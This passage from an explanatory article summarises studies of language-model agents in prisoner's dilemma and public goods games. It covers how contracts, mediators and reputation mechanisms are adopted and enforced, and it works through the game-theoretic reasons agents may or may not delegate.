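| Study and rule | Who adopts the rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues, repetition and reputation | The researchers impose it | Other agents' reactions |
| Tewolde and colleagues, mediator | Agents propose, vote and choose whether to delegate | The mediator moves for those who delegate |
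| Tewolde and colleagues, contract | Agents propose and vote, and all must sign | Automatic payments |
| Zhu, Lin and colleagues, gossip | The researchers impose it, but agents choose what to say | Other agents' reactions |
| Sajja and colleagues, contract | Agents negotiate and can walk away | The other agent's reaction |

Even when the researchers enforce the contracts, agents have to recognise a good proposal. In a sample ballot from Tewolde and colleagues, one contract gives cooperators 5 points and takes 8 from defectors, while the other takes 6 from cooperators and gives defectors 11. The models usually proposed sensible contracts: 81% of proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in the public goods game made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did. Agents usually signed the winning contract.

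With two players and a penalty of 6, signing can't hurt a player who reasons correctly. If the partner refuses, the contract is void and nothing changes. Refusing can still be an equilibrium choice, because a player who expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing. GPT-4o had less justification for rejecting a mediator. It sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

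In larger groups, correct reasoning can also lead an agent not to delegate to a mediator, much as o1-mini mostly avoided the sanctioning institution in the public goods games. In CoopEval's three-player public goods game, each player gets 1.5 points if all cooperate. If a mediator cooperates whenever at least two players delegate, the third can defect on its own and get 2 points, while the others get 1 each.

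A mediator that cooperates only if all three agents delegate removes this temptation, since anyone who stays out then gets 1 instead of 1.5. But if one agent mistakenly refuses, the whole group loses its gain. If each agent independently delegates 80% of the time, all three delegate in about half of games.
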